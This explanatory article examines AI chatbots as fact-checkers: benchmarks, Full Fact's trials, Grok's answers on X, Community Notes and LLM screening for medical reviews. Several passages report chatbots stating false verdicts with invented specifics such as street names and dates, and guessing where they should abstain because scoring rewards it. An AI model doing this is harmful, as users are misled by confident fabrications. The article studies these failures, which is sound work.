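| What Llama 3.1 70B received | FEVEROUS | ClimateFEVER |
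|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 62% | 83% |
| The claim and the evidence | 82% | 84% |
| The same, with the evidence 80% of the way through 8,192 tokens | 70% | 44% |

On FEVEROUS, a collection of claims about Wikipedia content, evidence made the model more accurate, but burying that evidence in irrelevant text erased more than half of the gain. On ClimateFEVER, the model was right 83% of the time with no evidence, but only 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss, when it was given the correct evidence along with several thousand words about llamas.

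Qwen3-32B, a newer model less than half the size, was much steadier. On average, it was more accurate with evidence than with the claim alone, wherever the evidence appeared and however long the prompt was. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training and design, and that size alone doesn't determine how severe it is. All five models are well behind the current ones, which may be even better at finding a passage in a long prompt. But text about llamas is easy to recognise as irrelevant. Real search results are mostly about the same subject as the claim and sometimes contradict each other, which the experiment doesn't cover.

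Some claims are hard to check even when the prompt contains only the right evidence. Judging a claim in the third collection, HOVER, requires combining facts from several articles. Providing the evidence raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 58% to 63% and Qwen3-32B's from 64% to 65%. These scores are not far above chance, since there are only two labels to choose from.

The same difficulty appeared in a larger test of newer models. Researchers at University College London and UNESCO tested 33 models on questions about climate change, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026). The leading models and the large open ones scored about 90% on most tests of knowledge and comprehension. When they had to say whether scientific evidence supported or refuted a claim, the best scored about 70% and the worst below 40%. The models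 could usually tell whether a single policy, such as a ban on building nuclear power stations, would increase or reduce warming, but their answers about two policies together were no better than chance.

### Claims too new for published evidence

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about the claims it was checking. Just before it published an article, its reporters asked ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) a neutral question of the kind a reader might ask. They asked again after publication. In the first five months, they found 39 major errors.

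When the chatbots were first asked, Full Fact's reporters usually knew the answer, but their article was not yet online. Besides searching for published evidence, journalists will, for example, ring the council that supposedly put up a poster, or find the original of a video and compare the buildings. Until someone publishes the result, a chatbot that relies on a web search can find only the false claim and the posts that repeat it.

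During the US and Israeli war with Iran, people shared a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed it in Tel Aviv, but described it as footage an Israeli outlet had first posted on 26 October 2024, showing a residential building on Corkidi Street. One of the Gemini models also dated it to October 2024. All three answers were wrong, but the street name and exact date made ChatGPT's look as if somebody had checked it.

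After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that an AI-generated picture of the window was real. All three corrected themselves once Full Fact's article was available. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error, saying that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

Publishing a fact-check did not always correct the AI systems' answers. When Full Fact asked again about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model cited its article and answered correctly, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. Grok had also claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, said Britain had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article on the claim, Grok withdrew the quotation but then wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor.

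Pictures and video are a growing part of the problem. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?*, confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of its fact checks from January 2025 to March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Some image generators add an invisible watermark that can let software identify AI-made images without a journalist's help. Full Fact and the University of Westminster found a watermark in only 36 of the 112 AI fakes they studied.

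The trial reports 39 errors but no error rate, and whether 39 is many depends on how many questions the reporters asked. They asked only about claims that a fact-checking organisation had considered worth checking.

OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's method. Full Fact used the companies' interfaces for software developers, which can behave differently from the apps most people use. It also gave the chatbots links to social media posts instead of the pictures and videos. OpenAI said this affected the results, and it probably did in some cases. When asked about a fake picture of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT described a car boot sale, which suggests that they may not have had access to the picture. If they couldn't open the link, they should have said so.

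Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". This is weak evidence, because Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it, and by then the website could find articles that had not existed when Full Fact first asked about the claims. The result shows that the website can repeat a fact check, as most of the chatbots in the trial could.

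### Facts that change with the date or the place

Full Fact followed the trial with a benchmark of ordinary factual questions, where the evidence has usually been public for a long time. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first of a series of reports planned over a year, covers 22 questions that the organisation put to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria:

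- factuality, or whether the claims in an answer are accurate
- transparency, which covers sources and the expression of uncertainty
- timeliness, or whether the information is current
- consistency between days and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. They did better than the trial might suggest, probably in large part because official answers to these questions were easy to find.

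Most of the errors involved outdated information. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives several examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek answered that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a weekly asylum support rate of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025.

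A model's training data ends at a fixed date, and older facts appear on more web pages. When a rate changes, the old figure stays on thousands of pages. A chatbot that searches has to identify which page is newer, and one that doesn't search can't detect the change. The switch from 2025 to 2022 and back shows that the same chatbots could give the right answer on other days. Whether they did may have depended on whether they searched, or on small random differences in how they wrote the answer, but the examples don't show which.

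Gemini made a more unusual error on 4 August. Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. Full Fact's staff worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August, which belong to the second half of the year. Both starting figures were accurate, so a reader who checked them would have found nothing wrong. An official half-year total would have avoided the problem.

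Models made similar errors when the answer depended on location. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules on many subjects, but several models gave a single answer as if it applied throughout the United Kingdom. Such an answer is wrong for some readers, and the question often doesn't mention where the person lives.

AI models can answer the same question differently in different languages, even when the facts are the same everywhere. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* reports that in the climate test by University College London and UNESCO, nearly half of the questions got different answers from the same model in different languages. Average accuracy was lower in the 12 other languages than in English, by a few points for some models and by 10 to 16 points for others.

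### Guessing instead of abstaining

In many of these cases, the best answer would have been that the available evidence didn't settle the matter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess instead because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A student taking such an exam does best to answer every question, and a model tuned to score well on such tests learns to do the same.

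Tests of fact-checking often reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. DeVerna and colleagues counted "not enough information" as wrong for every claim, so guessing could raise a model's accuracy but never lower it.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should take points away for errors and state the penalty in the instructions. They choose a threshold t, such as 75%, and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

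This penalty makes the threshold the model's best policy. If the model has a probability p of being right, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses t/(1 − t) with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Because 1 − t is positive, the expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Below that, the model does better to abstain and take the zero. A model that is 60% sure would have these expected scores:

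| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | Abstain |

The top row is the usual kind of test, in which even a model that is 1% sure should answer.

A penalty can also change which model looks better. In the 30-language test by Saju and colleagues, GPT-4o was right on 73% of the claims it classified but declined 43% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B was right on 63% and declined only 10%. These figures are enough to work out approximate scores per claim:

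| Penalty for an error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.43 |

Llama wins if errors cost nothing, and GPT-4o wins narrowly if an error costs as much as a right answer earns. At a penalty of 3 points, both would have done better to abstain on every claim. (The models had no instructions about a penalty, and might have abstained more often if they had.)

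The right threshold depends on how the verdict will be used. A low threshold is acceptable for listing posts that a journalist will review, since the journalist will catch many of the errors. A label shown to millions of people with no further check needs a much higher one.

The rule only works if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model with 90% confidence but 60% accuracy will answer at a threshold of 75% and lose an average of 0.6 points per claim. Penalties during training give developers a reason to correct this, but they don't provide the model with better information about the limits of its knowledge.

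Outside research tests, chatbots still seem to decline too few questions. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested how well language models answer questions about public services, using more than 22,000 prompts. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models tried to answer almost everything and rarely replied that they didn't know. According to the Open Data Institute, the quality of every model's answers varied widely, with a "long tail" of poor ones. An average score doesn't show these poor answers, and a person who gets one has no reason to suspect it. Giving the models sample answers to follow, a common way to improve results, made their answers shorter and less accurate.

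### Errors in answers about the news

News questions combine most of these problems because the facts are recent and changing, and early reports are often wrong. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in many countries and languages. Pivot to AI's summary, *AI gets 45% of news wrong*, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information.

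The headline "45% of news wrong" is misleading because the 45% includes problems other than factual errors. Pivot to AI's claim that 31% of answers were "seriously wrong" is also misleading. In the study, 31% is the share of answers with serious sourcing problems, such as a missing source or one that doesn't support the statement. Such an answer may still be accurate, but the reader can't easily confirm it. The relevant figure for accuracy is 20%.

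The closest thing to a 2026 follow-up comes from Forum AI, which has no connection with the broadcasters. It put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and announced the results in May. The Straits Times reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, including nearly 52% of Grok's.

The two studies differ too much to show whether chatbots got worse between them. Only two chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini, were in both. The 36% covers only questions about elections and counts any factual error, while the broadcasters' 20% covers major inaccuracies across the news. Forum AI also graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from foreign affairs specialists. If that model makes the same kinds of mistakes as the chatbots, some of its grades will be wrong. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked to see the underlying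 data.

### What better models can and cannot fix

Better search and better reading should remove many of the errors that come from evidence already on the web. Qwen3-32B handled long prompts better than a larger, older model, and a search engine that matches meanings would find many of the abstracts that a word search missed. But in the climate test, the best of 33 recent models still misjudged about three in ten claims when it had to weigh scientific evidence.

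Fixing outdated answers requires changing what the chatbot does as much as improving the model. A chatbot that always looked up office-holders, rates and official statistics would have named the right prime minister, provided the official page was up to date. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, has asked AI companies to build in this kind of check, according to TRT Haber. When rules differ between the parts of the United Kingdom, a chatbot has to ask where the person lives or give all four answers, and today's models can do either.

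Even an improved model can't find evidence that nobody has published. An AI system with the right tools could do some of a journalist's work, such as looking for a watermark or comparing the buildings in a video with street photographs, and that would be enough to identify some fakes. But it can't read a statement that a council hasn't made yet, or employment figures for a month that the statistics office is still counting. It also can't settle by itself which period is the fair one to compare, and the verdict on George Osborne's claim about household income depended on that choice.

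When the evidence needed to check a claim is missing, a better model can still detect this and abstain. Whether it does depends on how its developers score errors and whether they think users will accept a chatbot that often declines to answer.

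## What happens when people on X ask Grok whether a post is true?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Since March 2025, users of the social network X have been able to tag it in a reply to a post, usually with some version of "@grok is this true?", and get a public answer underneath. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured a median wait of 59 seconds in early 2026. Perplexity, a chatbot from another company, answers the same way through its own account.

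Grok's fact-checking on X is probably the largest public trial of AI fact-checking so far. Users choose the claims, often within hours of an event, and researchers can study the exchanges because they are public. Most of the findings concern models that X has since replaced. None of the large studies covers Grok 4.3, which xAI released on 30 April 2026 and which was answering all the tagged requests when *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) examined it.

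### Who asks, and about what

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected the English-language fact-checking requests that people made to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version of their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. The latest of several revisions, from September 2026, is titled *Fact-checking using AI* and adds Lin and Pennycook as authors. According to Wack and Warren, it counts 1,555,275 requests.

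Most requests concerned politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Earlier studies found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers or ordinary people, so it probably doesn't come from a slant in one company's model. The ratings don't measure how accurate each party's posts are overall, because the chatbots rated only posts that people chose to question.

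Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, took a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in all languages, from March to May 2025. Users asked Grok to verify something in about 18% of their messages and asked for other information, such as who was in a picture, in 37%. The other messages included arguments, jokes and requests for edited images. In the sample, 77% of users asked only once. The true share is probably lower, because someone who asked several times may appear only once in a random sample.

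### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts that both chatbots had answered. The results changed between versions:

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts rated by the fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| The fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

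In the February version, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers significantly less often than they agreed with one another. In the newer figures, the two rates are about the same. The gap has shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4, which is too small to mean much with 188 posts. More than half of the change came from the fact-checkers, who agreed with one another less often on the larger set of posts.

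Agreement of 59.3% is a fairly low standard. The ratings had three categories (true, false and uncertain), so two people choosing at random would agree on a third of the posts. If the categories were equally common, 59.3% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.39, below the 0.52 that Lim reported for PolitiFact and the Washington Post. Posts on X may be harder to rate than politicians' statements, since one post can combine several claims with a joke or a picture from somewhere else. The percentages also weight all disagreements equally, so calling an obvious fake real counts the same as calling a weak claim false instead of uncertain.

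Grok and Perplexity also often disagreed. In the February version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false. Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through the interface for software developers, and these agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the Grok account on X did. Testing only through that interface would therefore have overstated how often the answers people received on X matched the fact-checkers' ratings.

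### Half of the doubted posts were true, according to Grok

Wack and Warren studied newer requests, from January and February 2026. They took a random tenth of the replies that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 requests. They then left out posts that had disappeared and posts that were themselves replies to other posts. This left 29,294 posts, and they recovered an answer from Grok for 24,439 of them. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 read the answers and sorted them by verdict:

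| Grok's verdict | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| True | 40.0% |
| False | 37.9% |
| Mixed | 20.0% |
| Declined to judge | 2.1% |

Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. This figure describes Grok's verdicts, some of which were wrong. Two people checked 100 of the answers, but only to see whether Claude had interpreted them correctly.

As a partial check on Grok itself, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the requests to a Perplexity model with web search, without showing it Grok's answers. Leaving aside posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve or called mixed, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They used these rates to estimate how many of the doubted claims would be true if Perplexity were always right. For this they counted requests instead of posts, which lowers Grok's share of "true" verdicts to 46.9%, because posts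 that Grok judged false attracted more requests. The estimate adds the "true" verdicts that Perplexity confirmed to the "false" verdicts that it overturned:

0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × (1 − 0.798) ≈ 0.502

The answer is still about half, but only because errors in the two directions nearly cancel out. On the same assumption, about 18% of Grok's true-or-false verdicts would be wrong.

These agreement rates are much higher than the 52.6% between Grok and Perplexity in the study by Renault and colleagues. One reason is that the higher rates leave out mixed and unresolved cases. Wack and Warren also told Perplexity to judge only the central claim and to ignore loose wording and missing context.

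Perplexity isn't always right, and two chatbots that search the same web can make the same mistake. NewsGuard found that in June 2025, the X accounts of Grok and Perplexity both confirmed a false claim that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Missing posts could also affect the result, because 11.5% of the questioned posts had been deleted, made private or removed by August 2026. If false posts disappear more often than true ones, the share of doubted posts that were true is lower than these figures suggest.

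Even with these uncertainties, the mixture is very different from the one in professional archives. Wack and Warren calculated that 39 fact-checking organisations rated only 8% of the claims they checked "true". A chatbot that doubted every claim would score well on claims from those archives and badly on the questions people ask on X.

Most of Grok's answers were hard for readers to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence.

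### A fake video in the Israel–Iran war

A two-month average is weak evidence about the first hours of a crisis. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts about the conflict that Grok made from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly half dealt with misinformation and verification.

One AI-generated video showed a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv, and had more than 6.8 million views. The person who uploaded it insisted it was real and invited people to ask Grok. Grok told the uploader the video was probably fabricated, but other users kept asking, and it answered 312 times in all. It sometimes denied the destruction to one user and confirmed it to another within the same minute. Some answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the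 only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

X has a separate system called Community Notes, in which users write short corrections to posts and other users vote on whether to show them. Before a note appeared under the airport video, 31% of Grok's answers said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Grok began to cite the note about a minute after the earliest known screenshot of it. It used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some later answers still called the video real.

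Grok's answers improved because users had supplied the missing evidence. *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, a study of Grok's answers about political misinformation, also found that Grok was least accurate when a false claim first appeared and became more accurate as experts responded. In Full Fact's trial, its articles improved chatbots' answers less reliably, since some chatbots still gave wrong answers after the articles were published.

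Grok sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from accurate reporting. It relied on reports from outlets such as CNN and CBS News when it confirmed another AI-generated video as real, this one of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv. The reports were evidence of attacks on Israel, but they did not show that the video was footage of one. Grok did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said it couldn't verify this.

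Grok made similar errors in later crises. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that it confidently gave users false information about American strikes on Iran, Alex Pretti's death and the attack at Bondi Beach. Mantzarlis advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news, but says research suggests it may be right more often than wrong over a large number of posts.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

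A user who qualifies as a contributor can write a note with sources, and must classify the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply average these ratings. Its software fits a model that predicts each one:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous rater u usually is, and iₙ is how helpful note n is after accounting for viewpoint. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software works out this scale from past ratings without asking about politics, but it largely matches left and right. X shows a note only if iₙ is above a set threshold.

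A made-up example shows the difference from a majority vote. Two notes each get ratings from 80 left-leaning users, who score −1 on the viewpoint scale, and 20 right-leaning users, who score +1. For simplicity, μ and iᵤ are zero.

| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Helpful, all | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Note B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.75 | 0 |

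Note A would win a vote, but the model attributes much of its support to the raters' politics. Note B has the higher iₙ because most raters on both sides found it helpful. The real system also pulls iₙ towards zero, which makes it harder for a note with few ratings to get a high iₙ.

Because the score measures agreement between people who usually disagree, rather than accuracy, a correct note can stay hidden if one side dislikes it. An incorrect note can also appear if both sides believe it.

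X also never shows a note that confirms a post, however good its ratings are. In 2022 it stopped such notes from earning "helpful" status because raters often replied that the post didn't need a note. X plans to allow them eventually, according to its documentation. Wack and Warren found the restriction in the system's public code, and counted 2,981 confirming notes on the posts that people had asked Grok about, none of them visible to ordinary users. If a post has no visible note, contributors may have confirmed it, or nobody may have looked at it.

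Wack and Warren suggest that X test showing these notes under the same standards as the others. They point out that contributors rated them helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). But their figures also give reason for caution, because contributors wrote almost as many confirming notes on posts Grok judged false (1,037) as on posts it judged true (1,046), and the notes on the "false" posts had slightly better ratings. Either Grok was wrong about many of these posts, or people often wrote confirming notes to defend false ones. The 60.6% is also only a share of all ratings, so it doesn't show whether the two sides agreed.

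### How many people see Grok's answers, and whether they believe them

Half of Grok's replies in the sample by Bobek and colleagues had 44 views or fewer, and the typical reply had no likes, reposts or replies. Most are deep in a conversation, where few people besides the person who asked see them, so each one misleads or corrects few people. A Community Note, by contrast, appears directly under the post, where everyone who sees the post can read it.

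In the data from early 2026, Community Notes contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of the posts that people asked Grok about, but X displayed a note on only 3.3%. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. X displayed notes more often on posts that Grok judged false (7.0%) than on those it judged true (1.6%).

Notes are also slower than Grok. When a post in early 2026 eventually got a visible note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok. Only 5.7% of these posts had a visible note before the first request, so Grok usually had to answer without the kind of help it later got with the airport video.

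Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States to test whether the answers change what people believe. According to the February version of their paper, seeing a chatbot's fact-check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' reactions differed by party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The same fact-check from Grok may therefore affect two readers differently. The experiment showed participants the fact-checks directly, whereas most people on X never come across them.

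Grok may be reducing the number of Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Three months is a short period for estimating a trend, and any other changes on X at the time could have contributed. Renault and colleagues also found a large fall in new notes, but they don't claim Grok caused it.

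Bobek and colleagues see Grok as an addition to Community Notes, not a replacement. In their data, posts with more requests to Grok were neither significantly more nor less likely to get a helpful note. This doesn't contradict the fall Zhou and Hou found. If some contributors stopped writing notes because Grok was available, there would be fewer notes across X, including on posts nobody asked Grok about, and Grok would have fewer notes to cite.

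### AI programs that write Community Notes

In September 2025 X began to let AI programs write notes too. Outside developers build the programs, which can propose a note once enough users have flagged a post. X labels the notes as AI-written, and human contributors rate them like any other note. nathanpmyoung's *World's First AI Community Note* describes an early program, which its developers called "mediocre". It sends the post to Perplexity, which searches the web and summarises what it finds with citations.

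Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own program on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote it. The program skipped 29.0% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and 6.9% because there was too little evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts.

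Contributors rated the AI notes higher than the human ones. The advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among contributors in the political centre, almost as large on the left, but only about 0.01 on the right. When contributors rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating in 71.0% of the comparisons, preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human one in 13.2%.

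The AI notes scored better than human notes for sources and neutral wording. They did not seem more accurate, since critical raters marked them as incorrect about as often (24.0% against 22.6%). Raters were more likely to consider the AI notes unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The program also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the kind Grok had made errors on during the war.

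X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. Human contributors can write a note as soon as they see a post, while the program had to wait for enough users to flag it, so its notes usually arrived later and had fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have been displayed was not statistically significant. Li and Bakker built and refined the program they tested, and other programs may do worse.

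CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) covers eight AI fact-checking programs and reports that raters judged some helpful much more often than others. One program's note placed a September 2025 incident after Donald Trump's presidency "ended in January 2021", which apparently left out his second term. Raters kept that note from appearing.

They also never approved a draft note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. The video was from October 2025. Contributors can see draft notes in order to rate them, and the error spread through screenshots of this one on X. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the claim, which he later deleted. The program eventually published a correction.

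The human raters may also have trouble keeping up. CJR found that well over three-quarters of the notes written by people and programs since September 2025 still had no rating. Indicator reported that programs wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes X displayed each day in the autumn of 2025, and about 18% in early January 2026. By May, eight programs were writing half of all Community Notes, according to the title of an article by Mantzarlis that Li and Bakker cite.

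Grok and Community Notes increasingly use each other as sources. Li and Bakker's program used a version of Grok for its research, and 2.6% of the human-written notes in their study cited Grok. Grok also cites Community Notes when people ask it about a post. If Grok gets a claim wrong, a note can repeat the error, and Grok can then cite the note as evidence.

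## What do AI relevance filters leave out?

By the time Grok or any other chatbot judges a claim, its search has already left out most of the web. A doctor who reads a systematic review also sees only a selection, because somebody first chose a few dozen studies from thousands. How much these filters miss depends on what counts as relevant, and people don't always agree on that.

### What relevance means

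A document is relevant if it helps someone with what they are trying to do, but a query often doesn't state that goal. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, used test queries that come with a note on what the person wants. One query is for information about the Nobel Prize, and according to its note, the person is preparing a presentation and would like the prize's history or stories about the winners. An article on the Nobel Peace Center, a museum in Oslo, is useful for that presentation but wouldn't help someone who wants to know how to nominate a chemist.

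Even trained judges often disagree about whether the same document is relevant to the same query. Mohtadi and Mackenzie (2026) summarise decades of research on this disagreement in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*. Judges differ in how they interpret the query, understand the task and apply the relevance criteria.

Medical reviewers reduce the disagreement by writing down their criteria in advance, usually covering the patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and type of study. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 45 reviews in which two people screening the same abstracts agreed with an average kappa of 0.82. That is far above the 0.52 between PolitiFact and the Washington Post, but reviewers would still disagree about whether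 to keep some studies.

### Moving the cutoff

In a made-up example, a filter gives each of 1,000 studies a score from 0 to 100, and 20 of the studies are relevant.

| Cutoff | Studies kept | Relevant studies kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 25 | 12 | 60% | 48% |
| 50 | 100 | 17 | 85% | 17% |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 100% | 5% |

Lowering the cutoff never reduces recall, because every study above the old cutoff is also above the new one. Precision usually falls, because most relevant studies have high scores and the added ones are mostly irrelevant. Lowering the cutoff from 50 to 20 finds the last three relevant studies but requires reading 300 more. The extra reading may be worthwhile for a review of a drug's side effects. A journalist who needs a few good claims to check by noon would do better with a cutoff of 80.

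Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, measured the trade-off with three small models from 2024. The models scored the records (titles and abstracts) from three finished reviews. The largest review, on an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, had 21,116 records, and the human reviewers had kept 322 of them for a closer look. The published percentages give these approximate counts at a cutoff of 50:

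| Model | Relevant records missed (of 322) | Irrelevant records kept (of 20,794) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82 | 2,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33 | 4,200 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 18,200 |

Llama missed very few relevant records because it kept almost every record. Its results were about the same at cutoffs of 25, 50 and 75, so it must have given most records a score above 75. By the researchers' measure, the best cutoff for Llama was 97 in this review but 55 in a review of vitamins and COVID-19. A team therefore can't safely copy a cutoff from someone else's review, even for the same model.

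The 82 records that GPT-4o mini missed were probably a less serious loss than they seem, because the human reviewers included only 25 of the 322 in the review after reading the full articles. Sciurti and colleagues also had the three models vote. The majority vote discarded some relevant records, but at all three cutoffs it kept every study that ended up in any of the three reviews.

### Screening studies for medical reviews

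Researchers have measured relevance filters most thoroughly in medicine, because each finished review provides a list of the studies that belonged in it. Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on five reviews, with subjects ranging from hernia surgery to heart failure drugs. The five reviews had 10,819 records in total, of which 181 were eligible. Adding up the results for the titles and abstracts gives:

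| Model | Records kept | Eligible studies missed (of 181) | Recall, all five together | Recall in each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 824 | 2 | 99% | 90–100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1,026 | 5 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 377 | 33 | 82% | 77–89% |

With Gemini, a person would read 824 abstracts instead of 10,819 and miss two eligible studies. This is a very good result, though each review has few eligible studies. In the hernia review, Gemini and Llama found all 18, but the 95% confidence interval for their recall has a lower bound of 77%.

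The models did less well with full articles, where the instructions were stricter. In a review of statins, Gemini missed none of the 30 eligible studies at the abstract stage, but it missed three to five, depending on the run, when it read the full articles. Looareesuwan and colleagues also restored the studies that a model had missed at the abstract stage before the full-article stage began. A filter that ran both stages without this correction would lose the studies missed at either one.

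Models can do even better when the question is simple. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to pick out randomised trials from 6,377 records about diabetes. It kept all 210 trials and 870 other records. The standard keyword filter from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, kept almost 2,000 irrelevant records and missed one trial, whose abstract used "RCT" instead of a word such as "randomised". Tran and colleagues call the task relatively simple, since the model only had to recognise a type of study.

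Other results are much weaker. Adam and colleagues ran 515 different prompts on three models and four reviews, once with titles and once with abstracts. Average recall across the 12,360 runs was 83.6%. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with human decisions on 150 records in a review. Llama 3.3 found 54 of the 80 relevant records (67.5%) and Llama 4 Scout found 64 (80%).

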